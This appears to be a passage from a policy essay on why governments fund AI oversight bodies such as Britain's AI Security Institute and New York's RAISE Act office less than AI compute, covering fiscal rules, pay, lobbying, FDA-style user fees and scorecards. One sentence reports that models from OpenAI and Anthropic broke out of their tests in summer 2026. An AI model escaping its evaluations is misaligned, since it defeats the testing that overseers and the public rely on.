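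The rules help explain one episode that credit claiming explains poorly. When Labour dropped the Edinburgh supercomputer in August 2024, it was still under Conservative rules that targeted the total deficit, so a pound spent on a machine counted as much as a pound spent on a salary. Labour adopted the present rules that October and promised the computer again the following June. Ministers stood to gain about the same credit both times. This sequence is only suggestive evidence that the rules mattered, because the government had also completed a full spending review in between.

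However, funding a body of AISI's size hardly strains the budget rules. In October 2026 the official forecast for the 2029-30 current budget was a surplus of £15 billion. That is a narrow margin for a whole government, but doubling AISI's budget of £60 million a year would use only 0.4% of it.

### AISI counts as research

AISI's budget almost certainly counts as capital anyway. National accounts treat research as creating a lasting asset, knowledge, even when the money goes on salaries. DSIT's definition of capital spending includes research and development, and DSIT lists AISI under research and development. It has also published an AISI budget for 2029/30, a year for which the Spending Review set no day-to-day budgets.

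The line between capital and day-to-day spending does not always separate equipment from staff. Until April 2026 DSIT counted even the cost of the UK Space Agency's corporate staff as capital. It then moved that cost into day-to-day spending, along with £21.5 million for cloud computing.

AISI therefore competes with supercomputers on roughly equal accounting terms. In 2026-27 its budget fell by 13%, from £69 million in the final plans for 2025-26 to £60 million. The budget of the unit that covers the AI Research Resource and Sovereign AI rose by £150 million, mainly because of those two programmes, and ARIA, the agency for high-risk research, got £36 million more. Accounting cannot explain the difference, because DSIT classes all of this spending as capital. DSIT's only explanation for the cut was that it followed the Spending Review settlement agreed with the Treasury a year earlier.

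The rules may do more to explain the kind of oversight Britain has. Enforcement lawyers and incident-desk staff do not do research, so their salaries would normally count as day-to-day spending. A Treasury following its own rules would therefore find it easier to pay people who study AI than people who police it, and the British system broadly fits that pattern. A government can still fund enforcement by charging the firms. DSIT expects to keep about £231 million of income from Ofcom in 2026-27 and £121 million in fees from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

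None of this helps explain the gap in the United States, which is much wider. The federal government has no separate capital budget, and Congress funds both buildings and salaries through annual appropriations.

### Pay and recruitment

Oversight bodies may also stay small because they cannot find staff. The British institute advertised salaries of £85,000 to £135,000 when it launched, according to The Stack, while the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. But The Stack also cited a 2018 *New York Times* report that OpenAI was paying researchers more than $1 million, and AI companies' pay has probably risen since. The institute now makes most of its offers between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a generous pension.

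Civil service hiring rules add delay, but officials can relax them. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a pilot that adapted the normal open-competition rules for AISI. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, said the arrangement let the institute compete for "highly technical, globally sought-after talent". The commission has since extended the approach to other organisations.

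Other governments have done less well. The European AI Office has struggled to fill the posts it announces, and the American centre has lost senior people. Washington is weakening the expertise that AI safety depends on, according to *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary on Federal News Network.

Low pay explains empty posts better than small budgets do. If good evaluators cost more than the civil service normally pays, an institute needs more money to hire the same number of them. A Treasury could reply that it should not give money to a body that cannot spend it. That argument might be somewhat persuasive in Brussels, but it is less so in London, where AISI has already recruited more than 100 technical staff.

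### Announcing other people's money

Private investment avoids both fiscal rules because the government does not spend the money. In November 2025 the UK government's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment* publicised £24.25 billion of private commitments from a single month, and more than £78 billion since Labour took office. AI Growth Zones are areas where the government speeds up data-centre building, and one in South Wales accounted for £10 billion of the commitments. Public support for the zone was up to £5 million, which is what AISI spends in a month. According to a note at the end of the release, work was under way to secure an investor to help deliver the site.

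The low cost explains why the totals grow so large, but not why ministers want to be associated with the money. They may want votes, or they may want to persuade other companies that Britain welcomes data centres, which would be a reasonable aim for a growth ministry even if no voter read the press release.

### The case for paying for growth first

The economic argument for AI investment is that the resulting growth could pay for it. When ministers launched their AI plan in January 2025, they projected that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5% a year and add £47 billion a year to the economy, according to Intelligent Data Centres' *UK Government unveils £47bn AI investment plan*. If the Treasury collected a third of that in tax, it would gain nearly £16 billion a year, which would pay for a great deal of oversight. The compute programme, at £2 billion over four years, would cover its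 cost if it produced about 3% of that revenue.

The projection was an upper limit, and the range the Treasury cited in October 2026 had a lower maximum of 1.3 percentage points. Most of the gain would come from companies adopting AI, which they can do with models trained abroad. But a chancellor could discount the estimate heavily and still reasonably conclude that compute was worth buying.

It would make no sense for governments to spend as much on oversight as on AI infrastructure, because oversight costs much less. A hundred more evaluators at the top of AISI's usual pay range would cost at most £19 million a year in salaries and pensions, so the £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer would pay them for about 40 years. This low cost also undercuts any claim that oversight is unaffordable.

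The case for growth is also more compatible with oversight than ministers' priorities might suggest. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending brings net benefits of £8 in the long run. AISI is part of the research budget, so this average gives no reason to favour a supercomputer over it. HM Treasury justified the October 2026 security money partly by arguing that it would give investors confidence and help drive adoption. On the same arithmetic as before, AISI would pay for itself if it produced 0.4% of the projected tax gain. Nobody has shown that it does, or that the supercomputer will produce its 3%.

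Sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on, is a separate argument for investment. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how two of America's most capable AI models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. Any hospital or bank abroad that relied on them had no say. A government that wants to avoid a repeat has a reason to build domestic capacity whether or not voters notice.

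A British minister quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* said the aim was to build technologies "that no one else can do without", which would give Britain something to bargain with. The £1.1 billion AI hardware plan, including up to £400 million to buy new kinds of chips, follows from that aim. The logic seems sound for chips but is weaker for supercomputers, because a British machine full of American processors would not have restored access to either model in June.

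In the United States the rival is China. Laffin (2026), in *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, argues that regulating AI would require a shared morality that the country has lost, so the realistic course is to beat China and hope that any catastrophes are small. Someone who believes this has no use for a regulator. But checking whether a model can break into a computer network does not require moral agreement, and the American centre's published tests of Chinese models are one way of competing with China.

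Rivalry is the strongest argument against rules that slow companies down, but a weak one against evaluators, who cost little and need not delay anything if they start work before release. Rasser's own conclusion is that America needs an option between doing nothing and shutting models down. Without trusted testing, officials have only those two choices when a model alarms them, and the one they made in June was not good for growth.

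### Doubts about state oversight

Some people who worry about AI still oppose a powerful regulator. One reason is capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The danger seems real for AI, since officials depend on a few developers for access and information, and some will hope to work for them later. Another reason is that a regulator that knows less than the companies may write rules that miss the problem.

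Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and also objects to one on political economy grounds. He estimates that AI developers were improving the efficiency of their algorithms by around 400% a year, so a rule that covers only the most advanced models today will soon cover much smaller firms. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that their users cause. The bodies would compete on cost and methods.

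Ball recognises that his design could let a developer choose a lenient inspector. He includes safeguards against this, but government officials would have to apply them, and they would need enough expertise to tell a good certifier from a bad one. He also wants developers to give models to the government for national security testing, so his objection to a central regulator does not extend to bodies like AISI or CAISI. That objection may still support keeping them fairly small, since he thinks the law can keep track of the few leading firms without a huge increase in state capacity.

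Another worry is that weak rules can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model and chooses how much to invest in its safety. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as medical advice, and can make it safer. The two companies share the revenue.

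A rule can backfire, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer and a specialist split revenue equally, each unit of safety in the finished product adds 4 to revenue, and the cost to each company is the square of the safety it adds. Without rules, each adds one unit, for a total of 2. If a regulator requires the finished product to reach 1.8 and holds only the specialist responsible, the developer can stop investing, because the specialist must meet the standard alone.

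| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Finished product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| The same, and the developer's model must reach 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |

The rule on the specialist reduces safety from 2 to 1.8, and the specialist bears the whole cost. When the regulator also sets a minimum for the developer, safety rises to 2.2 and the companies' combined profit rises from 6 to 6.36. With a slightly different split, both would earn more than without rules. Laufer and colleagues found that safety rules can backfire in this way in a wide range of settings, though their model assumes strict penalties and, in this simple version, customers who pay more for safer products.

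This argument concerns where to place a rule, and it counts against Britain's policy more than against its evaluators. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that most AI systems should be "regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. Rules at the point of use fall mainly on the specialist. Whether developers have cut their safety work in response is a separate question, and existing rules on medical devices or lending may not count as weak.

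Critics can also point to failures that testing did not stop. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's work before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Dodds used this to argue for compulsory checks before release. Her argument is more convincing than the sceptical view that the institute achieves little, because AISI could not have blocked Grok whatever it had found.

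### What companies want

Lobbying alone might explain why oversight budgets are small, if companies dislike oversight and have access to ministers. American companies must report each quarter how much they spend lobbying the federal government and which subjects they raised. British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. These records show access but are less useful for judging influence. A company that asked for a bigger testing budget and fewer liability rules would report one spending total for both, and a British entry may give the purpose of a meeting in only a few words.

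Companies do not uniformly oppose oversight. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, as Workday did in the April 2026 letter to Congress. Their support does not prove that they want strict scrutiny, because a company can also cite voluntary federal testing as a reason against binding state rules. The industry is also divided, as Anthropic's $40 million for pro-safety campaigning showed.

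Laufer and colleagues' model suggests that a large developer has a commercial reason to praise regulation at the point of use and resist duties on its own models. In their worked example, the developer earns most when the rules apply only to the specialist, and they report that such rules leave the developer better off in many cases. This is not evidence that lobbying produced the British policy, which ministers may have chosen because sector regulators already existed.

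Lobbying should explain why governments lack oversight powers better than why they spend little on oversight. A $10 million testing budget costs AI companies nothing, but a power to demand records or delay a release could cost them a great deal. Credit claiming explains the lack of powers less well, because politicians seeking votes would have good reason to confront large technology companies, and polls show that many voters want AI controlled. The absence of compulsory testing in Britain and at the federal level in the United States is therefore some evidence of industry influence, though governments that believed the case for growth would also have chosen not to require it.

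### How to tell the explanations apart

HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* gave Britain's intelligence agencies a real-terms increase of £600 million, while AISI's budget went down. Much of what the agencies prevent never becomes public, so they would be among the first to lose funding if politicians funded only what earned them credit. Fear of blame for an attack probably helps the agencies, as does a general belief that the threat is real. An oversight body can therefore grow without being visible if ministers are sufficiently afraid of what would happen without it.

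DSIT also pays for projects that few voters have heard of. The Matrix programme, which replaces back-office systems for eight government departments, has a lifetime cost of £938 million. A digital map of underground pipes and cables cost £42.6 million, and DSIT expects it to bring more than £4 billion of economic growth over ten years. Projects like these survive because officials can put a figure on the benefit. The lack of such a figure is probably a larger part of AISI's difficulty than the credit-claiming explanation allows. If the institute could estimate the losses it prevented and the Treasury still refused to pay, credit would look like a better explanation.

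The backlash against data centres offers a different test of ministers' motives. Those who want credit would be expected to stop attaching themselves to projects that voters dislike, while those who believe in growth would carry on. President Trump looks like a believer. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, describes him as wholly committed to AI, with "zero interest" in public disdain for it. But he also renamed the technology to improve its image, so he cares at least somewhat what people think. Clearer evidence would come from a government that kept paying for compute but stopped holding ceremonies for it, which would suggest that it had funded compute out of conviction and publicised it for credit.

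AISI and the compute programmes will compete for the same capital budget again in Britain's next Spending Review, due in 2027 under the Treasury's commitment to hold one every two years. If AISI's share still grows without a new incident by then, neither credit nor fear of blame will be an obvious explanation. If the extra £120 million proves to be a one-off, the rise will look more like a response to the incidents of 2026 than a change in how much the government values oversight.

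## Ways to make oversight politically rewarding

A politician who funds AI oversight gives up money that could have gone to something popular, and gets little credit for it. Reformers can try to increase the credit or reduce the amount of money the politician gives up. New York State tried several ways of doing this in 2026, and medicines and transport regulators have used others for decades.

### Publishing what the tests find

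The careful voter in the earlier example learned almost nothing from a quiet year, but published findings would give her something to judge. Suppose that competent ministers fund testing and incompetent ones do not. A minister who funds testing can announce, in 60% of years, that evaluators caught a dangerous fault before release. A minister who does not can announce one in 20% of years, because a company or a foreign institute sometimes finds a fault anyway. After an announcement, the voter's belief that the minister is competent is

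(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

A year without an announcement lowers the belief to 33%. Funding the tests therefore raises the belief by nearly 17 points on average, the same gain the minister got from the extra effort on the new computing centre.

Real testing bodies would struggle to match this. The 60% is generous, because evaluators have to find a serious fault, the company has to fix it, and someone has to be free to talk about it. An announcement is also less convincing if any minister can make one. If a minister with no testing programme could pass off trivial faults as dangerous in half of all years, an announcement would raise the voter's belief only to 55%. The findings should therefore come from someone who gains nothing by exaggerating them. This fits the experiments in which people thought better of a legislator after reading an outside assessment.

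The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air crashes and other serious transport accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's own regulators. It cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft, and has long relied instead on publishing its evidence, its finding of probable cause and its recommendations. The transport secretary has 90 days to answer recommendations addressed to the department. A secretary can claim credit for accepting a recommendation and will look bad if a similar accident follows a refusal.

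The NTSB investigates crashes that the public has already heard about, so its work gets attention that testing an AI model before release would not. The closest AI equivalent would be an investigator with the right to publish an account of incidents like the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

New York's new RAISE Act does not go that far. Its final text, on the New York State Senate website, exempts developers' incident reports from the state's freedom of information law. From January 2028 the office that receives the reports must produce a yearly report, but the information on incidents will be anonymised and combined. A governor could announce the number of incidents, but could not easily describe one that the office helped to contain.

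Publishing details of a fault can help attackers, and a developer that shares its models voluntarily may stop if the results embarrass it. Waiting until the company has fixed the fault, as security researchers commonly do, removes much of the risk from attackers but does less to keep developers cooperating. An incident office could start with something less sensitive, such as a plain record of what AI failures have cost. The 2035 Initiative notes that in disaster policy, information about past costs can increase support for preparedness even without any estimate of future losses.

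### Charging the developers

A legislator who wants more inspectors normally has to find the money every year, at the expense of something else. User fees, which regulated firms pay to fund their own regulation, cover much of this cost, so the legislator has to take less from other spending. The best-known example is the fee that drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992.

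Before then, companies waited a long time for decisions on new drugs. The FDA blamed its limited ability to hire reviewers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. The industry accepted fees on conditions that the biotechnology trade association BIO (2026) still lists: the fees had to be reasonable, all the money had to go to reviewing drugs, and the FDA had to commit to review targets. Congress also required the agency to keep spending at least as much of its own appropriation on reviews as it had in 1992, adjusted for inflation. Without that rule, legislators could have cut the appropriation as the fees came in.

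The fees had large effects, which Congress's auditors measured in GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002).

| | Early 1990s | 2000 or 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewing drugs and biological products | 1,277 (1992) | 2,346 (2000) |
| Staff on all other FDA work | 7,736 (1992) | 6,571 (2000) |
| Share of review spending paid by fees | 7% (1993) | nearly 50% (2001) |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
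| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |
| Median approval time, biological products | 15 months (1993) | 22 months (2001) |

The staff increase is the clearest result. How much the fees sped up approval is harder to tell, since comparing two dates cannot rule out other causes. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* points out that the law set deadlines for the agency to act on an application, not to approve it. For standard drugs with ingredients new to the American market, approval times had started to rise again, from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 months in 2001.

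The table also shows that the rest of the FDA lost more than 1,100 staff. To keep collecting fees, the agency had to spend a rising amount of its appropriation on reviews, and to be safe it usually spent more than the minimum. Congress also did not provide enough money for pay rises. The agency made up the difference by cutting elsewhere, and it inspected fewer makers of medical devices. An AI regulator that charged for evaluating models could leave its incident desk short of money in the same way.

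Critics worry more that a regulator dependent on industry fees might change its decisions to keep its funding, a fear described in *Models for financing the regulation of pharmaceutical promotion*. Industry paid for 75% of the FDA's scientific reviews of branded and generic drugs in 2017, according to ProPublica figures in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Fees still made up over 70% of the human drugs budget in 2025. The agency and the companies renegotiate the terms behind closed doors every five years, as *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* explains, although the FDA must also meet with patients and other members of the public.

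It is much harder to show that fees made drugs less safe. GAO found that companies withdrew 1.56% of the drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 for safety reasons, and 5.34% of those approved from 1997 to 2000. But the rate rose only from 3.10% to 3.47% between the eight years before the fees and the eight years after, and the FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to support a conclusion. The controversial approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 revived the charge that industry had captured the agency. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* traces the problem partly to officials moving between the FDA and industry, which could also happen in an agency funded entirely by taxpayers.

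AI developers have less reason than drug companies to accept fees. A drug company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so its fees went toward shortening a costly wait. An AI developer in Britain or the United States can release a model without any government test, so a fee would buy it nothing it needs. The exception would be a developer in the United States that preferred paying for federal oversight to facing fifty sets of state rules.

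New York dealt with this by making payment a condition of doing business. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate an advanced model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the state's cost of administering the law. The shares are "pro rata", but the act does not define the calculation or cap the total.

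This design avoids some of the FDA's difficulties. The office sets the charge to cover its costs and doesn't promise faster decisions in return, so companies have less to bargain over. The sums would be trivial for large developers. If eight of them equally shared the $20 million a year that the House science committee proposed for the federal testing centre, each would pay $2.5 million. But with so few companies paying, the office would lose a noticeable share of its funding if one or two left the state or refused to pay. Congress could also override the law. Roll Call reported that the draft AI framework led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override many state AI laws.

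### Taking a share of the compute programme

Governments could also attach oversight funding to spending that ministers already want to announce, so that it doesn't have to compete for money every year. If they reserved a fixed percentage of every compute programme for evaluation, funding for testing would rise automatically with each new supercomputer. A minister would need no separate reason to fund evaluators and would have to break a public rule to cut their funding.

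One precedent outside AI is the American programme to map the human genome, which from 1990 set aside 3% to 5% of its budget for research on the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics. This funding created a lasting field of scholarship, but scholars do not carry out inspections. The 2021 American infrastructure law is a closer precedent in one way, because it reserved a fraction of 1% of many programmes' funding for the officials who audit them. However, those auditors look for waste and fraud and do not judge whether a technology is safe.

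No government seems to have adopted a fixed share for AI, though some have placed the two kinds of spending side by side. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would write both the American testing centre and the National AI Research Resource into law without linking their budgets. New York has gone further, as a new testing centre at Binghamton University will use the computing power of Empire AI, a consortium with a centre at the University at Buffalo, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). *New York launches Empire AI consortium* (2024) reports that New York put $275 million into the consortium. The state and its university system are contributing $25 million to the testing centre, about one-eleventh of what went to Empire AI.

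Reserving a small percentage for oversight would provide less money than it sounds. In Britain, 5% of the £2 billion for compute would be £100 million, or £25 million a year over four years, which is less than half of AISI's current £60 million a year. Ministers would have to reserve 12% to match the £240 million AISI already had. In the United States, 5% of the research resource's $30 million would be only $1.5 million.

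Linking oversight funding to investment would also expose it to cuts in the investment programme. If evaluators had been counting on 5% of the budget for the Edinburgh supercomputer, which Labour dropped in August 2024, they would have lost £40 million at once, though the models they test would have been as dangerous as before. Treasuries generally dislike earmarking for this reason. A share of a supercomputer's time is easier to defend than a share of its budget, since evaluators need computing power anyway and AISI already has priority access to some of Britain's.

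### Places, jobs and an economic argument

Politicians can also make oversight look more like investment by holding public events for it. On 21 September 2026, six weeks before she stood for re-election, New York governor Kathy Hochul held a news conference in Manhattan with the attorney general and the two sponsors of the RAISE Act. She announced that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer, would be deputy director of the state's AI oversight office and its first full-time employee (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). She also called President Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

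Governor Hochul announced New York's AI testing centre twice, as ministers do with supercomputers: first in January, with a $30 million donation from Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and others, and again a week after the election (Spangler (2026), *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). The centre has a site, famous academic leaders and more than 80 contributing researchers, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), which cites Politico. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) called it the first of its kind in the country.

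These events suggest that politicians can sometimes claim credit for oversight, though they do not show that Hochul won votes as a result. She may also have been unusually well placed to claim credit, because she had imposed a year-long moratorium on large data centres in July and testing AI fitted the same message.

A physical site brings local objections. Binghamton University had to explain on social media that it was not building a data centre, according to Pipe Dream, its student newspaper. Some students replied that they would rather see the money spent on things like campus dining. A site also makes an institution harder to close, which helps in bad years but could tie up money in a building even if the evaluators would do better work elsewhere.

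The economic version of the argument is aimed at finance ministers as well as voters. Kate Chaney, an independent Australian MP, makes it in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations. Australia gave its new safety institute A$30 million over four years, and she wants up to A$100 million a year, about 13 times the current annual rate. She argues that a good institute would attract testing and compliance businesses, which tend to gather where institutions are strong. She also argues that it would help Australia avoid clumsy regulation, because officials who lack expert advice may overreact and crush a useful industry.

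The second part is more convincing because it describes a benefit that an institute could provide at home, whatever other countries did. The first depends on Australia getting ahead of other governments that are reading the same argument, and Chaney does not estimate the jobs or revenue it would bring. She points out that AISI, with 16 times the funding, was able to test Anthropic's Mythos model while Australia was not. Money surely helped, but AISI also started earlier and has unusually close ties to the prime minister's office and the intelligence agencies.

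The British government wants to build an industry around AI assurance, meaning services that measure and verify whether AI systems do what their suppliers claim. In 2024, DSIT estimated that more than 500 companies sold such services in Britain and that the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. It has since promised an £11 million fund to support innovation in the field. Ministers can visit these companies and promote the jobs and exports they create.

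Assurance firms, though, usually work for the companies they check, and a firm that often gives failing results may lose clients. If ministers come to judge oversight by the size of this market, they could end up with a thriving export industry and nobody with the power to see a developer's files. The economic argument carries a similar risk for a public institute, which has a reason not to scare business away if its budget depends on attracting it.

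### Having a proposal ready

Politicians take more interest in oversight after something goes wrong, but their interest may not last. Voters' concern about flood protection faded quickly in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, and *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* found a gentler decline in support for prevention as the pandemic receded. Advocates who start drafting proposals after an incident may finish after interest has faded.

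Even a huge crisis does not guarantee funding for prevention. In September 2021, when COVID-19 was killing well over 1,000 Americans a day, the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic. Congress never funded the plan on anything like that scale, even though it was detailed and costed and surveys showed voter support for prevention.

Attaching oversight funding to a bill that legislators already plan to pass can help. When the FDA's fees came up for renewal in 2002, Congress included them in a bioterrorism law passed in the year after the September 11 and anthrax attacks. The new terms let the FDA spend fees on monitoring drugs already on the market, and the agency planned to spend $71 million on this over five years. Congress would probably have renewed the expiring fees anyway, but the law also provided money for a gap in the agency's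 safety work when protecting the public was popular.

New York was also ready, because its legislature had passed the RAISE Act in 2025, before models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026. By September the law still needed staff, so Hochul could respond to the incidents by hiring someone. In Washington, the House science committee had a bill for the testing centre but no agreed budget or headcount. Obernolte withdrew an amendment to lift a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, because the right number was not yet clear.

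Advocates could fill that gap now with a costed plan that states how many models the centre should test, how many evaluators that would take and what they would cost. They could use AISI as a benchmark, since the $100 million a year that Obernolte suggested would pay for an organisation roughly a quarter larger than AISI was before its October increase. After the next incident, a committee could then vote for a worked-out budget rather than a guess.

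Laws passed after an accident tend to address only that accident. If hacking alarmed Congress, it might fund hacking tests and nothing else. Emergency funding also tends to arrive as a lump sum, which suits equipment better than salaries. A proposal that authorises posts for several years would have a more lasting effect, even if it provided less money in the first year.

### Making neglect visible

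The prospect of blame can give ministers some of the incentive to fund oversight that credit cannot. In the earlier example, nine in ten competent ministers and six in ten incompetent ones funded testing, but the voter learned whether hers had done so only after an incident. Suppose an auditor publishes this every year. Before allowing for whether the year was quiet, a voter who reads that the minister funded testing is 60% confident that the minister is competent, and one who reads that the minister refused is 20% confident. Every reader's confidence is now 40 percentage points higher if the minister funds testing than if the minister refuses, whether or not there is an incident.

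Hardly any voters will read an auditor's report. If one in twenty hears about it, the average gain is 2 points, about what funding was worth as insurance against a 7.5% chance of an incident. A scorecard might therefore double a small incentive. It would have more effect if journalists and opposing candidates used it, and Arnold's argument about opinions that voters might later form suggests they would.

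An outside study can tell legislators things an agency has little reason to advertise. In May 2002, while Congress was considering whether to renew the FDA's fees, GAO briefed the staff of the Senate committee that had requested its study. GAO showed which parts of the agency had lost resources to faster reviews. The renewal also relaxed the spending rule that had led the FDA to overspend on reviews. This is consistent with GAO having had some influence, though it was not the only body pressing for changes.

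The RAISE Act requires the oversight office to send its yearly report to the leaders of both parties in the legislature, and an opposition leader has good reason to read it. The report has to cover developers' incidents and suggested changes to the law, but its required contents wouldn't show whether the governor had given the office enough staff. Requiring a few more figures would fix this, such as how many of the office's posts are filled, how many incident reports are still unread after a month, and what share of released models were tested beforehand.

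Scorecards can be badly wrong. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second for their ability to deal with epidemics. Both had far more COVID-19 deaths per person than many countries ranked below them. The index counted laws, laboratories and plans, but it could not measure whether leaders would use them well. An AI scorecard that counted institutes and published frameworks would have the same flaw, and governments would soon learn to produce whatever it counted.

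Scrutiny can also discourage politicians from creating anything to scrutinise, as Weaver's theory predicts. A minister might avoid a poor grade for a struggling institute by never setting one up. A useful scorecard would have to include governments that do nothing and rank them last.

### When the visible work crowds out the useful work

All these methods encourage a testing body to do more of whatever they reward. Suppose an institute can run 20 tests a year. Rechecking an updated model finds a fault 15% of the time, but the faults are too dull to make the news. A dramatic new hacking test finds a fault 5% of the time, and each one is reported. Twenty rechecks would find three faults on average, while twenty hacking tests would find one. If the faults are equally serious, the rechecks are better for the public, but the minister will prefer the hacking tests because they bring publicity.

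The FDA's experience suggests that an agency can hit its published targets while more applicants wait through extra rounds of review. The FDA's targets covered the time it took to respond to an application, so it could meet them by sending the company a letter listing what remained to be settled. It approved 54% of standard applications for new drugs and biological products in the first round of review in 1998, but only 37% in 2001. GAO also found that some reviewers may have skipped training to meet the deadlines.

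A second danger is that a minister who takes credit for a body's findings will want a say in which ones are published and when. The American centre's public reports on its model reviews stopped after a presidential order, and nobody outside government could insist that they resume. New York's centre has a different weakness, because its principal donor, Secunda, also chairs the board of Empire AI, which supplies the centre's computing power. SUNY, the state university system, presented the centre from the start as an extension of Empire AI, and the RAISE Act exempts Empire AI from its rules. None of this is improper, but if the centre found a fault in a model built on Empire AI's machines, it would embarrass its own patron.

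Party politics makes the problem worse. Hochul presented oversight as a contrast with Trump, and a White House official replied to her September announcement by attacking "a patchwork of conflicting state laws". The administration has a task force to challenge such laws in court. Oversight associated with one party can lose its funding when the other wins, as the disaster programme Project Impact did in 2001.

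NTSB investigators choose what to examine and publish their findings on their own authority, and politicians get credit or blame for how they respond. An AI institute could work the same way if it published its results on a fixed timetable, including those from tests that found nothing, and reserved part of its budget for routine work that ministers could not redirect. A minister could then announce that a company had fixed a fault, or that the government had accepted a recommendation, without having influenced the test.

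Even this depends on politicians' restraint. In May 2025, President Trump removed a member of the NTSB before the member's term ended. A minister who wants credit may also dislike a timetable and prefer a laboratory that can open on a convenient day. Fees may protect an institute's budget from such a minister, but only a legislature that wants to read the institute's findings can protect its freedom to publish them.
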